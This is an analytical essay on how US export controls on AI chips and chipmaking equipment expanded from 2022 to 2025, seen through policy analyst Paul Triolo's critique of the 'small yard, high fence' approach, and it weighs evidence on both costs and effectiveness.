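# Paul Triolo on the 2023–2025 expansions of US chip controls and the AI Diffusion Framework

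## Who Paul Triolo is and what "small yard, high fence" meant

Paul Triolo is a technology policy analyst in Washington who writes about China's chip industry and US attempts to hold it back. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of the most powerful chips for training and running AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. The Biden administration widened these export controls in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning that Washington would restrict few technologies but restrict them strictly. Triolo argues that the yard kept growing, that officials never showed what each expansion did for US security, and that the expansions cost US companies heavily.

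### Career and clients

Triolo studied electrical engineering at Pennsylvania State University and started out at a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley. He then spent more than 25 years in the US government analysing China's rise as a technology power, and later founded the technology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group. He is now a partner and technology policy lead at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, where he advises clients on political and regulatory matters in China and elsewhere, according to the firm's biography of him, DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*. He is also an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and a former non-resident senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

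Triolo's firm has clients with a stake in the rules he criticises. A disclosure in his contributor profile, The Wire China's *Paul Triolo*, lists semiconductor firms, consumer electronics makers, social media companies and parts of the AI supply chain among the firm's clients, without naming any. ISIG's *Paul Triolo*, an industry group's biography, adds that he personally leads the firm's work for several AI clients. These ties don't make his arguments wrong, and they probably explain why people in the industry talk to him. But chip companies mostly stand to gain from looser controls, so his account of their losses needs support from people without the same clients.

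Much of Triolo's writing on chips is in a series for the policy journal *American Affairs*, whose author page lists four long articles by him. The first, from early 2021, covered the Trump administration's controls. The second, *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, appeared in February 2024 and covered the October 2022 package. In a companion piece for the think tank CSIS, *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, he wrote that most commentary adopts Washington's viewpoint and accepts its premises, whereas he had written from the viewpoint of the global industry. He also said he had withheld details of his sourcing because the subject had become so sensitive in both the US and China. That is understandable, but it means outsiders cannot check some of what he reports about Chinese factories.

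### The October 2022 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, announced the package on 7 October 2022. It gave military reasons first, saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military planning. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the announcement, sets out nine measures, most of which fall into four categories.

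BIS put high-performance computing chips, and computers containing them, on its list of controlled goods. It did the same with certain chipmaking machines. It then added end-use controls, which depend on what a product will be used for and not only on what it is. Under these, a supplier needed a licence to ship even an otherwise unrestricted item if it was going to a Chinese supercomputer, or to a Chinese factory making chips beyond a set level of sophistication. BIS drew that line in three places:

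- logic chips, the kind that do calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if they used the newer three-dimensional transistor designs;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND, the flash memory that stores files, at 128 layers or more.

Smaller nanometre figures and higher layer counts mean more advanced chips. Triolo has since objected that nobody in the industry considered these levels cutting-edge even in 2022. BIS would by default deny licences for factories owned by Chinese companies, but would judge multinationals' factories in China case by case.

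The fourth part of the controls applied to "US persons", a legal category that includes citizens and companies. From 12 October, they needed a licence to support the development or production of such chips at these factories. Triolo later said that US firms had to pull staff out of Chinese plants and so knew much less about what was happening there.

Triolo had expected a broad package. Shortly before the announcement, he told the New York Times that Washington wanted "granular control" over US technology used in chipmaking, with a veto over sales to particular Chinese companies. His firm, Albright Stonebridge Group, reposted the comment as *Paul Triolo on American export controls on tech*.

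### How the legal tools work

Under a licence requirement, a company can still export if BIS approves its application, sometimes with conditions. The effect depends on how BIS reviews applications. It almost always refuses under a presumption of denial, but may well approve under case-by-case review. *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a short Congressional Research Service brief, reports that in 2020 BIS refused only three of 482 licences to release controlled technology and know-how to Chinese nationals.

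BIS uses the Entity List to name foreign companies, institutes and individuals whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to sell to them. The list's weakness is that it covers only those it names, so each time a business escapes it, officials have a reason to add more names. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Huawei, a Chinese technology company already on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with US suppliers.

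The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods that never enter the country. If a factory in Taiwan makes a processor for a customer in China, an ordinary export rule would not cover the sale, because neither the chip nor the seller is American. The foreign direct product rule does cover it, because the factory depends on American machines or design software. The rule matters so much for chips because every high-end chip in the world has some direct or indirect connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal summary from Cambridge University Press.

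BIS had tried this method on Huawei in 2020, and Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, cut ties with Huawei. In October 2022 BIS extended the method to advanced computing chips and supercomputer parts bound for China, and tightened the terms on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Triolo had already written, in an op-ed excerpted in Albright Stonebridge Group's *Paul Triolo on what new U.S. chip rules mean for businesses*, that the rule might soon reach dozens of Chinese organisations and that the administration's "containment strategy has broadened".

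### Sullivan's speeches and the "Sullivan Doctrine"

Sullivan (2022) explained the thinking behind the package three weeks before it was announced. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech to a technology summit in Washington on 16 September 2022, he said the old approach to export controls no longer suited the times. The United States had used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

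Under a sliding scale, the limit on what China may buy rises as the best technology improves, so advanced chips eventually become ordinary exports. If the goal is instead the largest possible lead, there is no obvious point at which to remove anything from the control list.

On 12 October, five days after the chip announcement, Sullivan presented the administration's National Security Strategy at Georgetown University. In that speech, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he acknowledged that think tanks and universities had used the phrase "small yard, high fence" for years. "We are now implementing it," he said, adding that the chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard.

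Triolo calls the result the "Sullivan Doctrine". A ChinaTalk podcast episode from that October used a similar label in its title, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society in early 2026, Triolo divides the doctrine into three parts. The United States would seek as large a lead over China as possible, keep the yard small and the fence high, and treat a long list of fields as major national security concerns, including semiconductors and the equipment to make them, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology.

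He finds the third part "somewhat contradictory" because a yard stays small only if officials are willing to leave most technology outside it. Once they describe whole fields as vital to security, there is some case for protecting every component in those fields. Triolo thinks the definition came to cover essentially entire supply chains, from semiconductors and pharmaceuticals to wind turbines, electric vehicles and batteries.

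Sullivan's September speech only partly supports this. He called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy "a national security imperative" while introducing the whole strategy, then turned immediately to public investment through subsidies for chip factories, an order on biomanufacturing and a climate law. His only examples of export controls were those on advanced logic and memory chips. Triolo's third part conflates public investment with export controls, but a government that thinks batteries matter to national security can build battery plants without banning battery sales to China.

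There is a better case that the first two parts conflict. Geoffrey Gertz, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, makes roughly this argument in a New York Times essay of 31 December 2024, which his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), posted in part as *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024). Gertz thought the strategy "made sense at first". But the administration was trying to transform technology competition with China while leaving the global economic order more or less alone, and he judged that it was falling short on both. He also described Biden's legacy as "a significant expansion in the scale and scope" of the restrictions. His view carries some weight because he had served in the administration and saw the point of the policy.

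### Three ways for a yard to grow

"Small" is vague, and the two sides often use it to mean different things. It helps to ask whether a new rule covers more products, more companies or more countries than the October 2022 package did.

| Direction of growth | What BIS changes | Position in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| More products | Adds goods to the control list, or lowers the level at which a sale needs a licence | The most powerful AI chips, certain chipmaking machines, and supplies for factories past the three thresholds |
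| More companies | Adds names to the Entity List, or toughens the terms for names already on it | Tougher terms on foreign-made goods for 28 listed Chinese organisations |
| More countries | Requires licences for sales to further destinations, or applies US law to goods made in more places | New licence rules for China, with some reach over foreign-made chips and supercomputer parts |

Growth under this test may be justified. When Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, redesigns a product to fall just under a limit and BIS lowers the limit to catch it, the yard contains one more product. Officials can fairly reply that they are closing a gap in an existing control. The test can show whether the yard grew, but whether it should have grown depends on the value of controlling the additional products.

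There are reasons to expect the controls to expand whoever is in charge. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article on the Cold War controls that Western countries applied to the Soviet bloc, describes how a deliberately selective list grew. Civilian and military technology were hard to separate, Washington repeatedly used the controls to punish Soviet behaviour in other areas, and members of Congress punished any sign of laxity. The article finds the same pressures at work on China policy. One former Biden official said, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard". By November 2024 Triolo was reporting, in American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, that Washington regarded steady expansion as necessary and annual updates as normal.

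Biden's officials maintained that the yard was still small. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, delivered at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, Sullivan (2023) said the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and rejected Beijing's claim that they were a "technology blockade". Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export controls, likewise spoke of a "scalpel approach". Sullivan also noted that trade between the two countries had just set a record. The yard was small relative to that trade, but Triolo found widespread scepticism on this point among Chinese chip companies and officials.

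Sullivan (2024) gave the fullest defence in October 2024, in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, where he set out at least four questions that officials asked before imposing a control. Is the technology foundational to national security, or likely to become so? Does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors will try hard to close, or is it behind and open to coercion? Can competitors get a substitute, at home or from a third country? How broad a coalition could Washington build and sustain around the control? He said the yard was small "and we're not looking to expand it needlessly."

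These are sensible questions, and a control that passed all four would be hard to call reflexive. But they only cover which technologies to put in the yard, not when to take them out or what a control will cost the American companies that sell the product. Triolo criticizes both omissions, and he maintains that the government did no cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls.

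## The October 2023 update: changing limits on AI chips

On 17 October 2023, a year after the first controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the test for which AI chips need a licence for China. The main rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covered more chips and applied to more countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS also added 13 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Triolo mainly objects to the chip test.

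### How the test changed

Training a large AI model means splitting the work among many chips, which constantly exchange results. The October 2022 rule therefore restricted a chip only if it had both high computing power and a fast interconnect, the link that carries data between chips. The link limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, a popular training chip, reached both limits. Nvidia kept the chip's computing power, slowed its link to 400 gigabytes a second and sold this version in China as the A800. It made a similar change to the newer H100 and called that version the H800. Both were legal, and the A800 became a top seller in China, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

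BIS concluded that chips like these were nearly as good for training as the ones it had restricted. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek later gave up some computing power to work around the slower link. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, according to an issue brief from ICLE, a law and economics research centre.

The 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test and used two other numbers. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The rule sorts chips into two tiers:

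| Tier | A chip falls in the tier if it has | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Total processing performance of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | Total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Seller may notify BIS and ship if officials do not object in a 25-day review |

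Chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres, such as those in gaming PCs, escape both tiers if they score below 4,800.

The A800 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the same as the A100. Multiplying that by 16 gives 4,992, which was above the new limit, so the A800 now needed a licence regardless of its link speed. It also exceeded the density limit, which BIS had set just below the A100's density. Rhodium Group, a research firm, puts that density at 6.04.

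Density matters because a buyer could otherwise avoid the 4,800 limit by using more, smaller chips. If Nvidia had cut the A100 in half, each half would score only 2,496. But its area would also halve, so its density would still be 6.04 and the rule would still apply.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, with a total processing performance of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It fell below the lower tier's first test by 32 points of performance and the second by 0.3 points of density, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence or notification.

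### "Moving the goalposts"

Triolo set out the industry's complaint in *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls*, a Wire China article subtitled "Moving the Goalposts". It opens with a December 2023 interview in which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim of the controls on advanced GPUs was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models". Triolo wrote that the industry's confusion about the goal peaked after the interview.

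The October 2022 announcement had started with weapons and military planning, while Raimondo's version would cover a Chinese company building a chatbot for shoppers if its model was good enough. The difference is smaller than it looks, since by the 2023 rule's reasoning, large models could help design weapons and speed up military decisions, whoever built them. But a company trying to guess which sale Washington would object to next would want to know whether the target was the Chinese military or Chinese AI in general.

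Triolo also applies the phrase to the technical limits. In early 2026, he said that Nvidia designed chips to meet the published rules and officials then "changed the goalposts". He says the company has twice had to rework its latest design for China "at great cost", though he gives no figure. In The Wire China in early 2025, he cited a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that revenue from China was half its level before the restrictions, which is a better indication of the company's overall losses. Other companies designing chips for China faced the same risk. Rhodium Group noted in its analysis of the 2023 rule that BIS might watch how companies adapted and then change the limits again.

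Emily Benson, then a trade specialist at CSIS, saw the update differently. In CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, published that October, she wrote that the original intention "remains unchanged" and that the update expanded the means of achieving it. On this view, BIS had always wanted to keep chips like the A100 out of China, and the update only closed a workaround.

Benson is right about the A800. It had the same computing power as a chip BIS had already restricted, and Nvidia had modified it specifically to get under the limit. It would be odd if a company's workaround determined what a rule meant. But this argument doesn't cover the whole update. BIS itself said the new limits expanded the scope of control, and Benson described the yard as growing, "however incrementally". She also noted that the government expected to update the rules every year, so companies could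 expect changes without knowing where the next limit would be.

### TSMC and the hidden customer

Triolo uses TSMC as an example of what this means in practice. The foreign direct product rule requires the Taiwanese manufacturer to apply US limits to chips it makes for Chinese customers. It had to judge whether a customer's design crossed a threshold and whether the customer was secretly ordering for Huawei.

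The thresholds changed what Chinese chip designers ordered from TSMC. In American Affairs, Triolo reported that US rules had mostly cut Chinese designers of AI chips off from TSMC by late 2024. Some, including MetaX and Enflame, had lowered the performance of their chips so that TSMC could keep making them. Nvidia had done the same with the A800 and H20.

Identifying the customer was harder. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, through Bitmain, Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. SemiAnalysis blames TSMC's weak vetting of end customers and calls the episode a huge failure of enforcement.

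The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had some warning of this kind of problem. After the 2022 rule, one commenter told it that foreign manufacturers would break the rules unknowingly because they often could not know enough about where their products would end up. BIS agreed that it had increased their burden, and in 2023 it gave chip factories an additional warning sign to look for. But the Huawei case is weak evidence that changing the limits caused such problems. Huawei had been off limits to TSMC since 2020, and TSMC would have needed to know its real customer even if BIS had never changed a performance limit.

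### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 is a better example of Triolo's complaint than the A800. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia, AMD and Intel that they now needed licences to sell chips it had previously allowed, and that applications would face a presumption of denial. According to Triolo, officials had realised that the H20 was ideal for inference (running a trained model).

The 2023 test was bad at identifying chips that were useful for inference. Total processing performance measures how fast a chip calculates, but inference also depends heavily on how fast the chip can read from memory. In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank who supports tighter controls, told a Senate committee that the H20's fast memory made it useful for running AI on a large scale. There were sensible reasons to worry about inference,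 but the 2023 rule had justified its limits by the need to control chips for training. This time, officials had widened the purpose of the controls as well as closing a gap.

The administration then changed course again and allowed H20 sales, in July 2025 according to Feith and in May according to Triolo. Triolo adds that BIS published no new performance limits, so companies designing chips for China could not tell what it would accept. Beijing disliked American talk of keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to US technology, and Triolo thinks it probably told companies not to buy the H20.

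In December 2025, eight months after Washington blocked the H20, President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a chip that Nvidia had not weakened for China. The H200's total processing performance is roughly 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit and over six times the H20's score.

Permission did not lead to many sales at first. In January 2026 BIS began to consider H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions. Triolo doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies meet some of these conditions, such as revealing their customers. By July the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial", as *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports. In August ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries. Most of each company's US allowance,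 thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation, called Hopper, then jumped to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them and did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt was apparently not due to a lack of effort at BIS, because The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

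### Did the limits slow Chinese AI?

Triolo has given different answers on whether the controls slowed China. In January 2025 he told WIRED that they had. In early 2026 he asked, "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?", and said that current and former officials had no clear answer. He may have meant mainly that the gain wasn't worth the cost, but he also cited the steady release of advanced Chinese models as a reason to doubt that the controls had slowed anything.

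The models' performance supports him. Chinese companies favour open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the lag between the best open-weight and closed models roughly shows how far behind China is. Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index of capabilities and found that this lag had averaged four months since January 2026. The gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

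If the aim was to stop China from developing frontier models, as Raimondo said, a lag of a few months is close to failure.

Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. He adds that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint.

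Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, reached a similar conclusion from the two companies' product plans. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a podcast interview, he said Huawei would not match Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, until late 2027, when Nvidia's best chip should be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. Feith projects 17 times for 2027, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both expect the gap to widen.

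China has such good models despite Huawei's limited chip output partly because Chinese companies have other sources of computing power. They bought A800s, H800s and H20s legally, and they rent chips in data centres abroad. They also use smuggled chips, which Feith puts at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, citing a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. He also accuses Chinese labs of copying American models by training on their answers. Triolo puts more weight on engineering, such as designs that use only part of a model for each task, though all of these explanations could be true.

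It is also hard to say how much of the chip gap comes from the October 2023 limits. McGuire's best evidence concerns manufacturing. Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world in 2019, and TSMC made it. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei produced no AI chips until 2024, when it made a much worse one. This is good evidence that controls can slow a company, but the controls responsible were the 2020 restrictions on Huawei and the limits on chipmaking machines.

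The 2023 rule had the narrower effect of reducing what China could legally buy. The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H800's total processing performance, so a Chinese lab would have needed six or seven times as many chips for the same computing power. That is a large loss for training but a smaller one for inference. The effect of a fixed limit should also grow with time. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China in 2023 that the original controls had frozen chip sales at roughly the best technology of early 2020. That would have been a minor handicap in 2022, but it becomes a serious one as everyone else gets better chips.

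So the limits have probably left Chinese companies with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. It is much less clear that this has held back their best models by more than a few months. Rankings of the best models could understate the damage, because a lab short of chips may still produce one excellent model while running fewer experiments and serving fewer customers. Triolo is right that officials should be able to say what the United States has gained from the limits and weigh that against the losses.

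### Triolo's sliding scale

Triolo wants to bring back the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022, so that the United States would restrict only the newest AI chips. He suggests setting the threshold at Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman generation. Rubin was due in late 2026, after the current Blackwell generation, and Feynman is due in 2028. BIS would review the limits regularly, considering their economic effects, and a standing panel of industry experts would advise on changes. BIS would also stop policing the smuggling of older chips such as the A100.

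Triolo's system would let companies plan. US firms would keep some revenue from China to spend on research, Chinese developers would keep using American software, and BIS could concentrate on fewer products. Regular reviews would still change the limits, but Triolo objects to changes that are unpredictable and usually tighten them, and his system would mostly loosen them on a schedule.

His panel would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the Bureau of Industry and Security already has technical advisory committees. The bureau said it had consulted them on the 2022 rule and worked with them extensively on the new chip limits. The companies evidently did not get what they wanted, but another committee may not fix that. A public assessment of what each limit costs and achieves would be a bigger improvement.

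Where Triolo sets the limit matters more. Restricting only Rubin and later chips would let Chinese buyers purchase Blackwell chips, which even the Trump administration has refused to allow. Restricting only Feynman and later chips would leave every chip on sale in 2026 unrestricted. Either limit would allow chips well beyond the H200, Triolo's example of a chip that is no longer advanced.

The main objection is that older chips still add useful computing power. McGuire told ChinaTalk that what matters is the quality of the chips multiplied by their quantity. When he worked on this in government, analysts assumed China could combine large numbers of weaker chips with no loss. If Feith's figures are right, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. The H200 is at least as powerful as the H100, so the reported allowances for ByteDance and Tencent alone would add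 around a tenth to that, wherever the companies ran them.

Triolo accepts much of this. He writes that Chinese firms can get "good enough" results by using more chips that fall below the US limits. He concludes that restricting individual chips achieves little, whereas McGuire sees a reason to restrict the total. Triolo's case would be stronger if Huawei could soon supply the chips anyway, because US companies would then be giving up sales for nothing, but on current estimates it cannot. And since his scale follows Nvidia's progress rather than Huawei's, each new generation of American chips would make an older one available to China even if Huawei had made no progress.

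Limiting how many chips each customer could buy would partly answer this objection, and the H200 licences appear to have included such a limit. Triolo's proposal allows for "flexible guardrails", but he does not say whether they would limit quantities.

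## The December 2024 rules: chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory

Limits on finished AI chips achieve little if China can make its own. On 2 December 2024 BIS tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and related software and restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), all of which Chinese companies needed to make AI chips. It also wrote two new foreign direct product rules and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Triolo's starkest warnings about cost concern chipmaking equipment. He says the equipment controls that began in 2022 "will cripple" American toolmakers.

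### Memory and machines

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked in layers beside an AI chip and supplies data fast enough that the processor doesn't have to wait for it. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market, and Huawei relied mostly on Samsung.

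BIS set the limit by memory bandwidth density, the gigabytes a stack can transfer each second divided by its area in square millimetres. Selling memory with a density above 3.3 to China requires a licence, which BIS will presumptively deny. The same rule applies to any company headquartered in China, so Huawei cannot buy the memory through a subsidiary in Vietnam. HBM2, a version from 2016, falls below the limit, though buyers are not allowed to use it for AI. Every later version exceeds the limit.

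The limit does not apply to HBM already attached to a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling China the H20, which uses the newer HBM3, while Huawei could not legally buy HBM3 for its competing chips. This helped an American company against its main Chinese rival. The package also came late, since Reuters had reported in July 2024 that HBM was a likely target, and Chinese companies were stockpiling it by early August.

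For equipment, BIS kept its 2022 structure, which restricts machines useful only for advanced chips across the whole of China, and machines that can make both old and new chips only for certain factories and companies. It expanded the first group to include some tools for making the vertical connections through an HBM stack, and the second to include machines that help with multipatterning, which builds up each fine pattern in several passes with extra rounds of depositing and etching material. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses this method with older lithography machines because it cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. BIS could make multipatterning harder for SMIC by restricting the other machines involved.

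### Foreign machines and reluctant allies

The two new foreign direct product rules can apply to a foreign machine if it contains a single chip made with American equipment. In 2024, practically every chipmaking machine in the world contained one. One rule covers advanced machines going anywhere in China, and the other covers a longer list of machines going to specially marked entities on the Entity List. Both also apply to machines made in American toolmakers' factories abroad. Those factories had grown quickly as the companies looked for legal ways to keep supplying China.

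BIS then exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. Japan's Tokyo Electron can ship from Japan under Japanese rules, but US rules apply if it ships from a country without an exemption, such as South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

These exemptions followed two years of argument. The United States had imposed the October 2022 controls alone and then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to match them. Both restricted some machines in 2023, but they resisted end-use controls and limits on what their citizens could do in Chinese factories, neither of which fitted easily into their laws. They and South Korea also disagreed that memory needed to be controlled. Triolo sees the exemptions as political cover that let Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales gradually without provoking China. He also takes seriously American toolmakers'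 complaint that the exemptions still allowed foreign competitors to sell more to Chinese customers and give them more support.

### What Triolo expected

Triolo had described much of the package in American Affairs on 20 November, twelve days before BIS published it.

| His forecast | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| New controls on HBM | Restricted everything more advanced than HBM2 |
| A substantial rewrite of the foreign direct product rule | Wrote two new rules |
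| About 130 organisations added to the Entity List | Added 140 |
| China's most important toolmakers among them | Mostly added Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries |
| CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM memory, left off | Left it off |
| Exemptions for Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea |

He had named AMEC, Naura and SMEE as examples of the toolmakers, and his forecast was correct for the sector as a whole. He thought CXMT was left off the list because it had tried to comply with the end-use controls and had bought a lot of Japanese equipment, and this explanation also looks sound. CSIS likewise points to the size of CXMT's orders, and cites an unconfirmed report that Japan had lobbied hard to keep the company off the list.

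He evidently had good information about the draft. He often withholds his sources, so this is one of the few chances to check their reliability. His accuracy about the rule's contents doesn't mean he was right about its effects, though. Triolo expected the new listings to add to suppliers' confusion, because they had never been sure which buildings on a Chinese site the 2022 end-use controls covered. CSIS thought a list of names would be easier to apply, especially for Dutch and Japanese officials with few staff. A name is easier to check than what a factory does with a machine, but BIS also gave exporters eight new warning signs to look for.

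### The cost argument

Triolo argues that the controls reduce American toolmakers' sales in China, leaving them less money for research. Chinese factories that can no longer buy American machines try out domestic ones, so each factory becomes a "technology incubator" for Chinese toolmakers. Eventually, he argues, those toolmakers can compete with American companies in other countries. He thinks the memory controls speed this up, because memory factories do not need the most advanced lithography and can show that a machine works before logic factories adopt it.

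Equipment makers have a lot of revenue at stake in the controls. In 2024, two years after the first controls, China still provided 36 per cent of revenue at both Applied Materials and ASML, and as much as 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron, according to congressional figures in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

Triolo relies on two studies. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues examined what happened to US suppliers when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or a similar list. They tracked the share prices of 156 suppliers before and after 250 such events from 2010 to 2022. From ten days before an announcement to twenty days after it, prices fell about 2.5 per cent relative to what a standard market model predicted. That was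 a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier and $130 billion in total.

The economists also compared suppliers that had listed customers with similar companies that exported to China but had none. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment fell. They became 50 to 75 per cent more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and they did not make up for the losses with new customers elsewhere within three years.

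This is good evidence that listing a Chinese company hurts its American suppliers, but it is weaker evidence for Triolo's argument about toolmakers. The suppliers came from many industries, and the study measured the effect of listings, not of technical limits on equipment. Its data end before October 2023, so they don't cover that month's update or the December 2024 package. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in capital spending, which they took as a sign that long-term investment opportunities had not changed much. Capital spending is separate from research budgets, but this finding does little to support the first step of Triolo's argument. Triolo calls the study independent. He is among the people thanked for comments in its revised version, which is ordinary academic practice.

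The second study, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, is closer to the subject. The CSIS researchers interviewed companies and gathered market data on how American machines were being replaced in China. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, both American toolmakers, paid for the study. Reinsch and colleagues report that the domestic share of China's chipmaking tools rose from 21 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2023, and that Chinese suppliers won 47 per cent of equipment tenders from Chinese foundries in the first eight months of 2023. Naura's revenue grew by about half in 2023. Some American companies said Chinese officials were telling customers to buy most of their equipment from an approved domestic list.

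That study came out on 19 November 2024, so it cannot measure the effects of the December package either. It covers about a year after the October 2023 update, but does not separate the update's effects from those of Chinese subsidies or earlier controls. Long (2025) later estimated in *Decoupling Risks* that US companies could lose about $77 billion in chip industry sales in a year, but that estimate is for a hypothetical complete break with China.

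### Sales, market share and share prices

Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the paper, which the RAND Corporation funded, Gregory Allen finds that the combined revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from China grew faster than their revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is partly an estimate. By his figures, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 per cent of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, and 3.2 per cent of the world total.

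Allen's figure of 9.6 per cent is a share of spending, while the much higher figure of 40 per cent is described as a share of tools. Chinese factories could buy many cheap domestic machines and still spend most of their money on expensive foreign ones. War on the Rocks also notes that Chinese toolmakers' growth had been largely in equipment for older chips. They were gaining share on either measure, but 3.2 per cent of the world market is so far weak support for the last step of Triolo's argument.

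The sales figures do not refute him, however. Allen himself thinks Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next round of controls. If so, some of the sales would otherwise have come in later years. In the other CSIS study, American companies also said that their sales in China would have grown much faster if Chinese customers had not been replacing American machines. If they are right, they could have lost business in China even as their sales there rose.

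Allen is more convincing on the incubator argument. China set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment in 2015, before the first major controls. The memory maker YMTC, Triolo's main example of a factory driven to domestic suppliers, began removing American technology in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. YMTC was reacting to US actions against other Chinese firms, so American policy contributed, but loosening the rules on YMTC might not win the business back.

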